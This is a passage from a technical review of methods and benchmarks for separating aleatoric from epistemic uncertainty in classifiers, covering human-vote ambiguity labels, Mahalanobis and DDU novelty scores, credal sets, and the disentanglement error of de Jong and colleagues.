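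A low correlation is necessary for disentanglement under the benchmark's definition, but not sufficient. Random epistemic estimates, for example, would have almost no correlation with any aleatoric estimate, but they would detect novel images no better than chance. If the true uncertainties are correlated, a correlation near zero would indicate that at least one of the estimates is inaccurate. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods whose estimates had the least excess correlation were not the ones whose estimates best matched the true uncertainties.

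## Separate estimators for human disagreement and for unfamiliar images

The correlation between a method's two estimates does not show whether either one is accurate. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore also compared every uncertainty score in their benchmark with two outside standards. For ambiguity, they used disagreement among people who labelled the same photograph. For novelty, they mixed clean photographs with corrupted ones and checked which scores separated the two.

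### Turning votes into ambiguity labels

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have one label per image, so they don't show which images are ambiguous. Other researchers later asked several people to relabel the test images. ImageNet-ReaL has these labels for 50,000 ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10H has them for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. CIFAR-10H contains 511,400 labels from 2,571 online workers, according to *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026).

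The share of votes for each class estimates that label's probability, and the entropy of these shares serves as the image's true ambiguity. The entropy is 0.325 nats if 45 of 50 people see a cat and five see a dog, and zero if all 50 see a cat.

An ambiguous image can look clear when few people label it. Suppose 90% of people would call an image a cat and 10% would call it a dog. Five annotators would all give the same answer about 59% of the time, and the entropy of their votes would then be zero. With 51 annotators, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

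With many votes, occasional mistakes can make a clear image look ambiguous. One careless click among 51 votes gives an entropy of only about 0.10 nats, but rank correlation depends only on the order of the images, so the click is enough to rank the image above all the unanimous ones in entropy.

The votes also depend on how the question is asked. Gala notes that ImageNet annotators gave significantly different answers when asked to pick the images that show a given class than when asked to pick the right class for a given image. Some ImageNet classes also overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "projectile" and "missile". People may split their votes between two such classes even if the photograph is clear. A photograph that shows both a dog and a cat causes a similar problem when annotators may choose only one label.

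Ties among the unanimous images limit the rank correlation that even a perfect score could reach. By the formula given earlier, the limit on CIFAR-10H is about 0.98, so noise in the votes matters more there than ties do. Mucsányi and colleagues say the highest achievable correlation on ImageNet-ReaL is unknown.

In a simpler version of the test, they ignored the amount of disagreement and checked only whether a score is higher for contested images than for unanimous ones. On CIFAR-10, this ranked the methods in the same order as the rank correlation, with one exception. The methods there seem to differ mainly in how well they separate contested images from unanimous ones, rather than in how well they order the contested ones by disagreement. On ImageNet, the two versions ranked the methods quite differently.

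### Matching human disagreement

On ImageNet, almost every method's score had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels, and no method was clearly best. An ordinary single network did better than at least two of the more elaborate methods, SWAG and loss prediction, which trains an extra output to predict the network's own loss.

If anything, the comparison favors the methods that make several predictions per image. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of combining these predictions into a single score, such as the entropy of their average or the variance between them, and used whichever worked best for each method.

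The rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.08 on this task, so the CIFAR-10 results were almost no use for predicting the ImageNet ones. The two sets of human labels were collected in slightly different ways, which may explain part of the difference. SWAG and loss prediction were among the best methods on CIFAR-10. The best method on average was a network with an extra output trained to predict whether its answer was correct. This makes sense for familiar images, because a network that has learned its task well makes most of its remaining mistakes on ambiguous ones.

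### Detecting mildly corrupted photographs

For the novelty test, half the images were clean ImageNet photographs and half came from ImageNet-C, with every type of corruption at severity two. The Mahalanobis method had the highest AUROC.

This method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. It first computes the average features μ<sub>c</sub> of each class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The squared distance of an image with features *f* from a class is

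(*f* − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − μ<sub>c</sub>)

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training images vary little. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated feature has one of 1. A difference of 10 from the class average adds 1 to the squared distance for the first feature and 100 for the second.

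The method measures the distance from an image to its nearest class at several layers of the network. Before measuring, it changes the image very slightly to bring it closer to that class, which tends to widen the gap between familiar and novel images. It then combines the distances into one weighted score. Finding the weights requires examples of both clean and novel images.

DDU also measures how typical an image's features are, but differs in several ways.

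| | Mahalanobis method | DDU |
|---|---|---|
| Layers used | Several | Only the last one before the outputs |
| Covariance | One, shared by all classes | One for each class |
| Changes the image before measuring | Yes | No |
| Needs examples of novel images | Yes | No |

Mucsányi and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis method's layer weights using ImageNet-C images at severity two, the same kind and level of corruption as in the test. No other method in the benchmark had this advantage. At severity three, deep and shallow ensembles overtook the Mahalanobis method, and at severities four and five it did worse than an ordinary network. Its AUROC still rose with severity, but the other methods' rose faster. Its lead therefore shows how well a detector can do when its designers know what kind of novelty to expect, but is weak evidence of how well it would detect unforeseen kinds.

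### Why DDU came last

DDU had the lowest AUROC in the novelty test, at 67.5%. On Dirty-MNIST, its feature density had separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 99.91%. The tests differ in the kind of novelty, the size of the dataset and the tuning of the methods.

The lack of corrupted training examples cannot explain why DDU came last, because the other methods, except Mahalanobis, did not use them either and still beat DDU.

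However, the scoring put DDU at a disadvantage. Mucsányi and colleagues always used DDU's density for this test, but for methods that make several predictions they used whichever score performed best, which was often one that includes ambiguity. Corruption can make an image more ambiguous as well as less familiar, so a score that responds to both will rise for both reasons. DDU's density is meant to ignore ambiguity, so it cannot benefit in this way.

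Hofman and colleagues provide evidence on the other two explanations. They tested DDU on two datasets of different sizes, using novel images that were either similar to the familiar ones or clearly different. For ImageNet, the similar images showed objects from outside its 1,000 classes, many chosen because they are easily confused with those classes. The clearly different images were close-ups of textures and photographs of plant and animal species. None of these images were corrupted.

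| Familiar images | Novel images | AUROC, DDU | AUROC, ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 89.9% | 87.2% | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clearly different | 93.5% | 91.2% | +2.3 |
| ImageNet | Similar | 68.1% | 77.7% | −9.6 |
| ImageNet | Clearly different | 79.8% | 77.9% | +1.9 |

DDU falls behind the other method only when a large dataset is combined with novel images that resemble the familiar ones. Both methods do worse on ImageNet, but DDU keeps a small lead there when the novel images are clearly different. On CIFAR-10, its lead is about the same for both kinds of novelty. DDU scores 68.1% on the similar images in ImageNet, close to its 67.5% on mildly corrupted photographs of familiar objects, which also resemble the familiar images.

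One likely reason is that DDU must estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class, with too few images for the number of features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at the layer DDU uses, but ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class. The training images of a class therefore do not vary in more than 700 directions, and the density cannot be computed without adding artificial variation. Small differences between images may then be lost or exaggerated. The Mahalanobis method avoids this problem because it estimates a single covariance matrix from all 1.28 million images. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither benchmark tested it.

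Tuning and implementation are also possible causes. Mucsányi and colleagues tuned the methods to predict the network's mistakes, not to detect novel images. Other results for DDU have varied widely between research groups. In active learning on CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues found an average accuracy of 67.3% when they used DDU's density to choose images. Hofman and colleagues found 81.4% with a similar schedule, although the two groups' results for random choice differed by only about 2 points.

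Separating these explanations would require testing the same trained DDU networks on corrupted photographs and on new kinds of object, then repeating both tests with a shared covariance matrix.

### Pairing Mahalanobis distance with softmax entropy

The Mahalanobis score had almost no correlation with human disagreement on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this a strength, because a novelty score should not respond to ambiguity. They paired it with an ordinary network's uncertainty score, which they used to measure ambiguity. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.15, compared with at least 0.78 between the two parts of the entropy decomposition.

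They hypothesize that the scores differ because they come from different parts of the network. Softmax entropy depends only on the final outputs, while the Mahalanobis distances are computed from features at several layers. The two parts of the entropy decomposition, by contrast, are computed from the same outputs.

However, the two scores also differ in their training data, because only the Mahalanobis method learned from corrupted images. One could test the hypothesis by limiting the Mahalanobis method to the last layer while still fitting it to the same corrupted images. If the correlation stayed near 0.15, the training examples would be the more likely cause.

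The two scores also separate the two kinds of uncertainty less completely than their low correlation suggests. The Mahalanobis score is unaffected by human disagreement, but the ordinary network's score rises on corrupted images, and at severities four and five it detects them better than the Mahalanobis score does. One would therefore have to check novelty first and use the entropy only for familiar images, as DDU does.

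The Mahalanobis score was also poor at predicting which clean images the network would misclassify. A complete epistemic estimate should help with this, because some clean images are unusual and the network has learned them badly. The score seems to measure only whether an image has been corrupted, which is narrower than epistemic uncertainty. If so, its correlation with entropy would stay low whichever layers it used.

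### Learning ambiguity from annotators

If the training signal matters, one could train an ambiguity score directly on human disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this for text, and the design would also apply to images.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a few concepts that people can understand, then the final label from those concepts alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts are food quality, service, ambiance and noise level, and the label is the overall sentiment. Mukherjee and colleagues attached five small, deliberately different concept predictors to a single language model. The variance between the five predictions is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained to predict how much the annotators disagreed about each concept, gives the aleatoric estimate.

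Annotators of the restaurant reviews could answer "unknown" when they could not tell what a review implied about a concept. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of "unknown" answers, while the best comparison method, a concept model with an ordinary ensemble, reached 0.356. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.287 with the model's mistakes, compared with 0.189 for the same ensemble method.

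The comparison methods had not learned from the annotators' disagreement, so a large gap was to be expected. In another experiment, the researchers varied only how they trained the aleatoric output.

| Training of the aleatoric output | Correlation with "unknown" answers |
|---|---|
| No separate output | 0.356 |
| On entropy, without human disagreement | 0.412 |
| As a learned noise level, without human disagreement | 0.523 |
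| On human disagreement | 0.785 |

Adding a separate output helped a little, and training it on human disagreement helped much more. At least on these reviews, what a score is trained on seems to matter more than which part of the network produces it. The epistemic estimate hardly changed across the four versions. Increasing the number of concept predictors from 3 to 15 raised the epistemic estimate's correlation with mistakes from 0.189 to 0.312 but left the aleatoric correlation at about 0.78.

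Both estimates use the same language model's features and could become positively correlated during training, so Mukherjee and colleagues go too far in arguing that the two must stay distinct because they depend on different parameters. The variance between predictions also shrinks when the predictors are confident, just as mutual information does, so it depends partly on how ambiguous a concept is. Mistakes are an imperfect check on the epistemic estimate because ambiguity causes mistakes too. None of these tests used novel inputs.

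Another concern is that the aleatoric output may partly detect that a topic is missing, which is easier than detecting that a passage can be read in two ways. If a review never mentions noise, every annotator may answer "unknown", and the review then gets the highest possible ambiguity even though the annotators agree completely. The correlation was strongest for the concepts with the most "unknown" answers, rising from 0.72 for food to 0.83 for noise.

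The accuracy of the sentiment predictions supports this suspicion. Mukherjee and colleagues split the reviews at the median of each estimate.

| | Low aleatoric estimate | High aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Low epistemic estimate** | 78.8% correct | 85.7% correct |
| **High epistemic estimate** | 56.6% correct | 65.3% correct |

The model was more accurate on the supposedly ambiguous reviews, at both levels of the epistemic estimate. One of these reviews is the single word "Disappointing," which gives no information about the food or the noise but is clearly negative.

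### Correcting uncertain concepts

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the distinction is useful. They replaced some of the model's predicted concepts with the correct values and measured how much final-label accuracy improved. One version corrected the concepts with the highest epistemic estimates, and the other corrected those with the highest aleatoric estimates.

| Texts | Gain from correcting high epistemic estimates | Gain from correcting high aleatoric estimates |
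|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 6.4 points | 18.7 points |
| Film reviews | 2.1 points | 19.1 points |

They conclude that people disagree most about the concepts that matter most for the label, while the model is often uncertain about rare details. Another possible reason is that the correct value of an ambiguous concept contains information that the text does not. A correction adds less when the text is clear and the model has misclassified it.

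This is consistent with the finding that ambiguous images waste a labelling budget in active learning. In active learning, a label is useful only if it improves predictions for other images, whereas the correction here applies directly to the text in question.

The test shows that the two estimates select different concepts, but some details weaken it. The researchers report correcting the top five concepts, although the restaurant reviews have only four. Correcting all four would make the two versions identical, so they must have selected concepts some other way, perhaps across many reviews at once. The film reviews had no record of human disagreement, and a language model supplied their concept labels, so the larger gap in the film-review row cannot be attributed to learning from annotators.

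### Representing uncertainty as a range of probabilities

The concept model also reports the lowest and highest probability that its five predictors give each concept. This range is a simple credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that a model treats as possible. Hofman and colleagues compared credal sets with ensembles, evidential networks, DDU and methods that only recalibrate a single network's probabilities.

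Their cleanest comparison applies two methods to the same ten trained networks. The deep ensemble averages the networks' predictions and measures novelty by mutual information. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability the networks give each class and considers every distribution within those limits. The lowest entropy among these distributions is the aleatoric estimate, and the gap between the highest and lowest entropy is the epistemic estimate.

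In the earlier example, two networks give an image a 60% and a 95% probability of being a 4, and the mutual information is 0.10 nats. Between these two probabilities, the entropy is highest at 60% (0.67 nats) and lowest at 95% (0.20 nats). The credal epistemic estimate is the difference, 0.47 nats.

| Familiar images | Novel images | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, credal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
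| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clearly different | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | Similar | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet | Clearly different | 82.0% | 82.8% |

The credal wrapper was better in all four tests, by 1 to 2 points. The networks were identical, so the gain must come from how their disagreement was scored. A credal method had the highest AUROC in all of these tests, but not every credal method does well. One that needs less compute, and builds the ranges around a single network, reached only 64% and 68% on ImageNet, well below an ordinary network.

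The scoring rule mattered even more for ensembles whose members share most of their weights. In Mucsányi and colleagues' novelty test on ImageNet, a shallow ensemble did best among the methods that make several predictions, but only with its best scoring rule. When scored by the parts of the entropy decomposition, it did no better than an ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues tested a similar ensemble on CIFAR-10 using mutual information, and it detected novel images no better than chance.

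Like the earlier tests, these novelty tests use familiar images that are mostly clear, so they cannot show whether the credal score would stay low for an ambiguous familiar image. The case of two networks and two classes gives some reason to expect that it would. If the networks give a class probabilities of 40% and 60%, the credal epistemic estimate is only 0.02 nats. If they give it 79% and 99%, which are equally far apart, the estimate is 0.46 nats. Because the estimate is small when the probabilities are close to even, the score would also miss a novel image for which every network gave nearly even odds.

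Hofman and colleagues tested credal sets on ambiguous images that several people had labelled, checking whether the annotators' vote shares fell within the range spanned by the networks. This test is stricter than rank correlation because it checks the probabilities themselves, not just the order of the images. On MiceBone, a collection of microscope images, the ranges of three credal methods contained the vote shares for only 3% to 5% of the images. On a small set of MRI scans, one method's ranges contained the vote shares for 83% of the images, but they were 67 percentage points wide on average, so they gave little information.

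Noise in the votes explains part of the failure on MiceBone, where each image has about 15 votes and the ranges average 12 to 16 percentage points wide. Suppose an image has even odds between two classes, and a method gives a range from 44% to 56%. That range is correct, but a class's share of 15 votes would fall within it only about 39% of the time. Even so, 3% to 5% is so low that the ranges themselves are probably wrong for many images. This can happen when the ten networks agree closely with one another but not with the people who labelled the images.

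## Changing the amount of training data and of label noise

Experiments with human votes or corrupted photographs test the scores of a trained network. Other experiments keep the test images fixed and change the training data. Removing training examples gives the network less to learn from but leaves each test image as ambiguous as before, so it should raise only the estimate of novelty. Randomising some of the labels makes them less predictable without changing the images, so it should raise only the estimate of ambiguity.

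| Change to the training data | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples | Should not change | Should rise |
| More random labels | Should rise | Should not change |

Any change where the table predicts none is leakage. The test doesn't require knowing the true uncertainty of any image. It also avoids a problem with measuring correlations across a fixed test set, where the two true uncertainties may themselves be related.

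### Training on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues ran a small version of the test that varied only the amount of data. They trained DDU's ResNet-18 on subsets of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged its scores over the test images. They also trained ensembles of five networks on the same subsets for comparison.

| Training data | Softmax entropy | Log feature density | Ensemble mutual information |
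|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.741 | −2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.658 | −7.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.045 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.830 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.319 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 0.231 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 0.275 | −325 | 0.048 |

As the amount of training data increased, density rose and mutual information fell, as they should if they track epistemic uncertainty. Softmax entropy did not consistently rise or fall. Mukhoti and colleagues describe it as roughly constant, although its highest value exceeded its lowest by 26% on Dirty-MNIST and 38% on CIFAR-10.

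They also report a correlation of 0.81 between mutual information and negative log density on Dirty-MNIST, but they calculated it from only the three averages in the table. Three pairs of unrelated random numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 40% of the time.

Log densities from different networks aren't on a common scale either. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so doubling all of them would lower the log density by 512 ln 2, or about 355, without making any image less familiar. The very large negative values at 1% and 2% may arise because each class then has only about 120 or 240 training items, too few to estimate how 512 features vary together.

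### Earlier signs that the estimates interact

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared several ways of obtaining multiple predictions from a network. They reasoned that aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data, so its estimate should be the same for every method.

They separated the two kinds of uncertainty with a method now called Gaussian logits. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each raw output (logit). Over several predictions for the same image, the average of the variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means represents epistemic uncertainty. To get a single score for either type, the method samples raw outputs around the average mean with the corresponding variance, converts them to probabilities, averages these and computes the entropy of the result.

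The aleatoric estimates depended on the method. In one test, the networks learned a curve whose noise grew steadily from left to right. Beyond the training range, a single network predicted that the noise would keep growing, but ensembles and Flipout, which learns a normal distribution for each weight, predicted constant noise. On photographs of faces that ten people had labelled by emotion, Flipout gave almost no epistemic uncertainty for any of the five images on which the labellers disagreed most, even when its answer was wrong.

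Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori conclude that the two estimates interact during training. Their evidence is suggestive, but they compared the face images by eye and never varied the amount of data or noise. The networks' accuracy on the faces also ranged from 70% to 78%, so some of the differences may come from how well each network had learned the task.

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) questioned whether average entropy and mutual information are appropriate measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and whether the two add up to total uncertainty. Their argument was mainly theoretical, but they supported it with experiments on images. According to de Jong and colleagues, Wimmer and colleagues changed the dataset or added noise, and took the resulting fall in accuracy as a sign that the corresponding true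 uncertainty had risen.

### A standard test on four datasets

De Jong, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues developed this logic into a standard test. Their paper's title and some of its content have changed between versions. Unless stated otherwise, the details below come from the 12 February 2026 version, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*.

They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a small table of wine measurements, and brain recordings of nine people imagining movements. On each dataset they tested deep ensembles of ten networks, Flipout, MC Dropout, and MC DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of neurons. They computed both estimates with the entropy decomposition and again with Gaussian logits.

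They varied the amount of data by training on seven class-balanced portions, from 1% to 100% of the training set. They varied the label noise by shuffling the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. According to an earlier version of the paper, they also shuffled the test labels, separately from the training labels. They left out the image noise that Wimmer and colleagues had used, because it might make the task harder to learn as well as less predictable.

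### Calculating the disentanglement error

De Jong and colleagues require two properties of a pair of estimates. Consistency means that each estimate follows its own kind of uncertainty. Orthogonality means that it doesn't follow the other kind, except where the two true uncertainties are themselves correlated. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error combines both properties:

error = ¼ × [(1 − ρ(*u<sub>a</sub>*, *U<sub>a</sub>*)) + (1 − ρ(*u<sub>e</sub>*, *U<sub>e</sub>*)) + |ρ(*u<sub>a</sub>*, *U<sub>e</sub>*)| + |ρ(*u<sub>e</sub>*, *U<sub>a</sub>*)|]

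Here *u<sub>a</sub>* and *u<sub>e</sub>* are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, averaged over the test set, *U<sub>a</sub>* and *U<sub>e</sub>* are the true uncertainties, and ρ is Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so negative accuracy is the proxy for *U<sub>e</sub>* when the amount of data varies and for *U<sub>a</sub>* when the noise varies.

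Suppose someone trains a network five times with these results.

| Training data | Accuracy | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the examples | 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 50% of the examples | 70% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All examples, no shuffling | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| All examples, 20% of labels shuffled | 70% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All examples, 40% of labels shuffled | 60% | 1.00 | 0.15 |

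In the top three rows, only the amount of data changes. The epistemic estimate has a correlation of 1 with negative accuracy, which is ideal, but the aleatoric estimate has a correlation of −0.5 instead of zero. In the bottom three rows, only the noise changes. The aleatoric estimate has a correlation of 1, but the epistemic estimate has a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero. The error is ¼ × (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25.

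Perfect estimates have an error of 0. Two useless pairs of estimates each have an error of 0.5. If both estimates are just the total uncertainty and rise perfectly with each change, the consistency terms are 0 and the leakage terms are 1. If both are random numbers uncorrelated with anything, the consistency terms are 1 and the leakage terms are 0.

The formula also ignores how much the estimate changes. An aleatoric estimate that changes linearly with accuracy counts as complete leakage, even if it only moves from 0.500 to 0.502 nats. An estimate that makes large but erratic jumps may count as very little leakage.

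### Results for the eight combinations

The table gives the average correlations over the four datasets, ignoring the sign of the leakage. The last column applies the formula to these averages.

| Method | Epistemic estimate follows data | Leakage into aleatoric estimate | Aleatoric estimate follows noise | Leakage into epistemic estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entropy decomposition** | | | | | |
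| Flipout | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| MC Dropout | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| MC DropConnect | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| **Gaussian logits** | | | | | |
| Flipout | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| MC DropConnect | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| MC Dropout | −0.40 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

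With the entropy decomposition, most methods were consistent but none was orthogonal. Even the best combinations scored closer to the useless value of 0.5 than to zero.

Gaussian logits did worse with every method. In all four cases, the epistemic estimate rose almost in step with label noise. With deep ensembles and MC Dropout, it also followed the amount of data poorly or not at all, which added to their errors. The response to noise may come from how the epistemic score is calculated, which makes it high for an ambiguous digit even when the networks agree. Suppose all the networks produce the same mean logits for an image, with 4 and 9 tied and every other digit much lower. The variance of the means is zero, but the score is the entropy of the resulting probabilities, which is 0.69 nats because the two digits are tied.

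De Jong and colleagues say that deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition performed best, but Flipout has a lower average error in their summary, 0.363 compared with 0.434. The ensemble figure is somewhat higher than the average correlations imply. By the formula, Flipout does better on CIFAR-10 and the wine data, and ensembles do better on Fashion-MNIST and the brain recordings, so four datasets aren't enough to rank the two methods.

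There is still a good reason to prefer ensembles. On CIFAR-10, their aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.93 with label noise, compared with only 0.59 for Flipout's. Flipout's estimate changed little with the amount of data, perhaps because it responded weakly to everything. Flipout also behaved differently in the 2022 result, where it attributed nearly all uncertainty to the aleatoric estimate. De Jong and colleagues used Flipout only in the last layers and with different settings, so knowing which method was used is not enough to predict how it will behave.

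The error can also guide the choice of settings. In a ResNet-18 with MC Dropout, the error was lowest at a dropout rate of 60%, while accuracy stayed about the same for rates up to 50%.

### What the theorems establish

De Jong and colleagues prove that testing consistency alone isn't enough. Predictive entropy rises both when data are removed and when labels are shuffled, so it would pass as an estimate of either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty without separating the two. This is a serious objection to benchmarks that check each estimate only on its own task.

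They also present a theorem that an estimate is disentangled if and only if it is both consistent and orthogonal. The theorem is close to a definition, and its proof assumes that the estimate is a weighted sum of the two true uncertainties plus random noise. Without that assumption, zero correlation does not rule out leakage. If the aleatoric estimate were 0.6 with little data, 0.4 with a moderate amount and 0.6 with plenty, and accuracy rose in equal steps, the correlation between the estimate and accuracy would be zero even though the amount of data affected the estimate.

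Mucsányi and colleagues define disentanglement by four conditions that largely match consistency and orthogonality, but they disagree with De Jong and colleagues about how to test them. Mucsányi and colleagues define true epistemic uncertainty as how much a network's prediction would vary if it were trained on different samples of data. They consider this impossible to measure in practice, so they test novelty detection instead. De Jong and colleagues define it as the gap between the model and the true function. If a network made the same mistake whichever sample it was trained on, it would have no epistemic uncertainty by the first definition but a lot by the second.

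### The test on ImageNet

The full test requires 54 training runs, or 540 networks for an ensemble of ten. To reduce the computation on ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues ran the test only once, with ensembles of three networks, four amounts of data from 25% to 100% and four noise levels from 0% to 75%. On CIFAR-10, using four levels instead of ten had changed the error by at most about 0.05. The reduced test is therefore accurate enough to detect large failures, but not to distinguish methods as close as Flipout and deep ensembles.

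The ensemble, trained from scratch, gave consistent and orthogonal epistemic estimates, but its aleatoric estimates still changed with the amount of data. These results are more encouraging than those in an earlier version of the paper, which had no ImageNet test and concluded that the available methods were inadequate.

The result also qualifies the correlations of 0.78 and above that Mucsányi and colleagues found between epistemic and aleatoric estimates on ImageNet. An epistemic estimate can rank images much as the aleatoric one does and still stay roughly constant on average when label noise increases. They fine-tuned their networks from shared pretrained weights, so the two results do not directly conflict.

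### Does the aleatoric estimate rise or fall with more data?

Mucsányi and colleagues ran a partial version of the same test in Appendix H.9 of their benchmark, training on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10. For most methods, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both fell as the amount of data grew. In de Jong and colleagues' experiments, however, the aleatoric estimate usually rose with more data, and for deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition it rose on all four datasets.

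The length of training may explain the difference. A network that passes over a small dataset only a few times learns a crude rule and classifies many images with low confidence, which raises its softmax entropy. De Jong and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. They trained every network for 100 epochs regardless of the amount of data, and the networks given fewer points learned simpler boundaries and had higher aleatoric estimates.

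To prevent this in the main test, they increased the number of epochs in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so a network trained on 1% of the data processed each example 100 times as often. With that much repetition, a network can memorise a small set and become confident about nearly every input, which would lower the aleatoric estimate. If the benchmark's networks had fewer training steps on the smaller sets, the two teams' results would have opposite errors. One could check this by stopping each network's training when its loss on a fixed set of held-out images is lowest.

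### Label noise can raise true epistemic uncertainty

The test assumes that shuffling labels leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged. But random labels also make the true probabilities harder to learn. Suppose a network is trained on 100 examples of the same kind of shape and estimates the probability of the label 4 as the share of those examples labeled 4. If the true probability is 95%, the typical error of this estimate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. If noise lowers the probability to 60%, the error grows to 4.9 points with the same number of examples, so epistemic uncertainty increases.

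Whether an epistemic estimate should rise therefore depends on what it measures. In this example, the variance of the predicted probabilities should increase about fivefold, but mutual information should hardly change, because it is roughly the variance divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a 4. With 100 examples, mutual information is about 0.005 nats in both cases. De Jong and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for mutual information in a simple case like this one, but it would unfairly penalise an estimate based on variance.

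Real networks may also memorise the wrong labels and disagree about similar test images if each image has one label and training continues for long enough. Mutual information would then rise, and part of the rise would be genuine, because the networks would have learned the task less well. When all the labels were shuffled, leaving nothing to learn, the epistemic estimate from the entropy decomposition fell. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that extreme noise may affect epistemic uncertainty. Leaving out the noisiest runs would be a simple way to check how much they influence the error.

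### Shuffled labels are not ambiguous images

Shuffling labels adds the same uncertainty to every image. If 20% of the labels in a balanced ten-class dataset are shuffled, a neat, visually unambiguous 7 has about an 82% chance of keeping its label and a 2% chance of getting each of the other nine. The entropy of its label is then 0.87 nats, which is higher than the 0.69 nats for an image equally likely to be a 4 or a 9.

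A network can pass this test by becoming less confident about all images equally, without identifying which ones are ambiguous. It can also fail the test because of leakage that doesn't change how it ranks the images. If leakage added 0.1 nats to every image's epistemic estimate, for example, the test would detect it, but any AUROC would stay the same. De Jong and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that they measured disentanglement for whole datasets and that individual predictions might be less affected.

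A more selective change, such as swapping labels only between 4s and 9s, would test individual images better. The aleatoric estimate should then rise for those digits and stay low for 7s, while the epistemic estimate should stay about the same for all three. Unlike Dirty-MNIST, this change would still not create shapes that look like both digits.

### Removing a whole class

Removing training examples at random makes the network less familiar with every class, but the test images still come from the same source, so none of them is novel in the way that a shoe is novel to a digit classifier. De Jong and colleagues tested novelty separately by leaving each class out of training in turn and checking which scores were higher for test images of the omitted class. They expected an AUROC well above 50% for the epistemic estimate and about 50% for the aleatoric one.

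| Dataset, deep ensemble with the entropy decomposition | AUROC, aleatoric estimate | AUROC, epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Wines | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| Brain recordings | 52.3% | 52.2% |

The two estimates detected the missing class about equally well. This test was one of three main experiments in an earlier version of the paper, but the 2026 version moves it to an appendix and leaves it out of the disentanglement error because the two estimates behaved so similarly. That is a weak reason, since a failure to separate the estimates would also make them behave similarly. A better reason is that researchers disagree about what an ambiguity score should be for a novel image, so there is no agreed value for the aleatoric estimate to match. Without this test, a method can have a low disentanglement error and still be unable to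 tell an ambiguous image from a novel one.

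## Scoring epistemic estimates against regret and known ground truth

Leaving out a class, adding images of clothing and corrupting photographs all test whether an epistemic score rises for unfamiliar inputs. But novelty detection is only a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, and two papers from 2026 argue that even a perfect epistemic estimate need not be the best novelty detector. Suppose a digit classifier receives digits chalked on a blackboard. They are novel, but if the network happens to give them the right probabilities, a correct estimate of its avoidable error would be low and would therefore fail the novelty test.

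Both papers score epistemic estimates against a direct target instead of a stand-in. Paplhám and colleagues use human votes to measure how far a network's predictions are from the best possible ones. Wizgall and colleagues generate data from known functions, so they can calculate the correct uncertainty at every input.

### Regret on a single image

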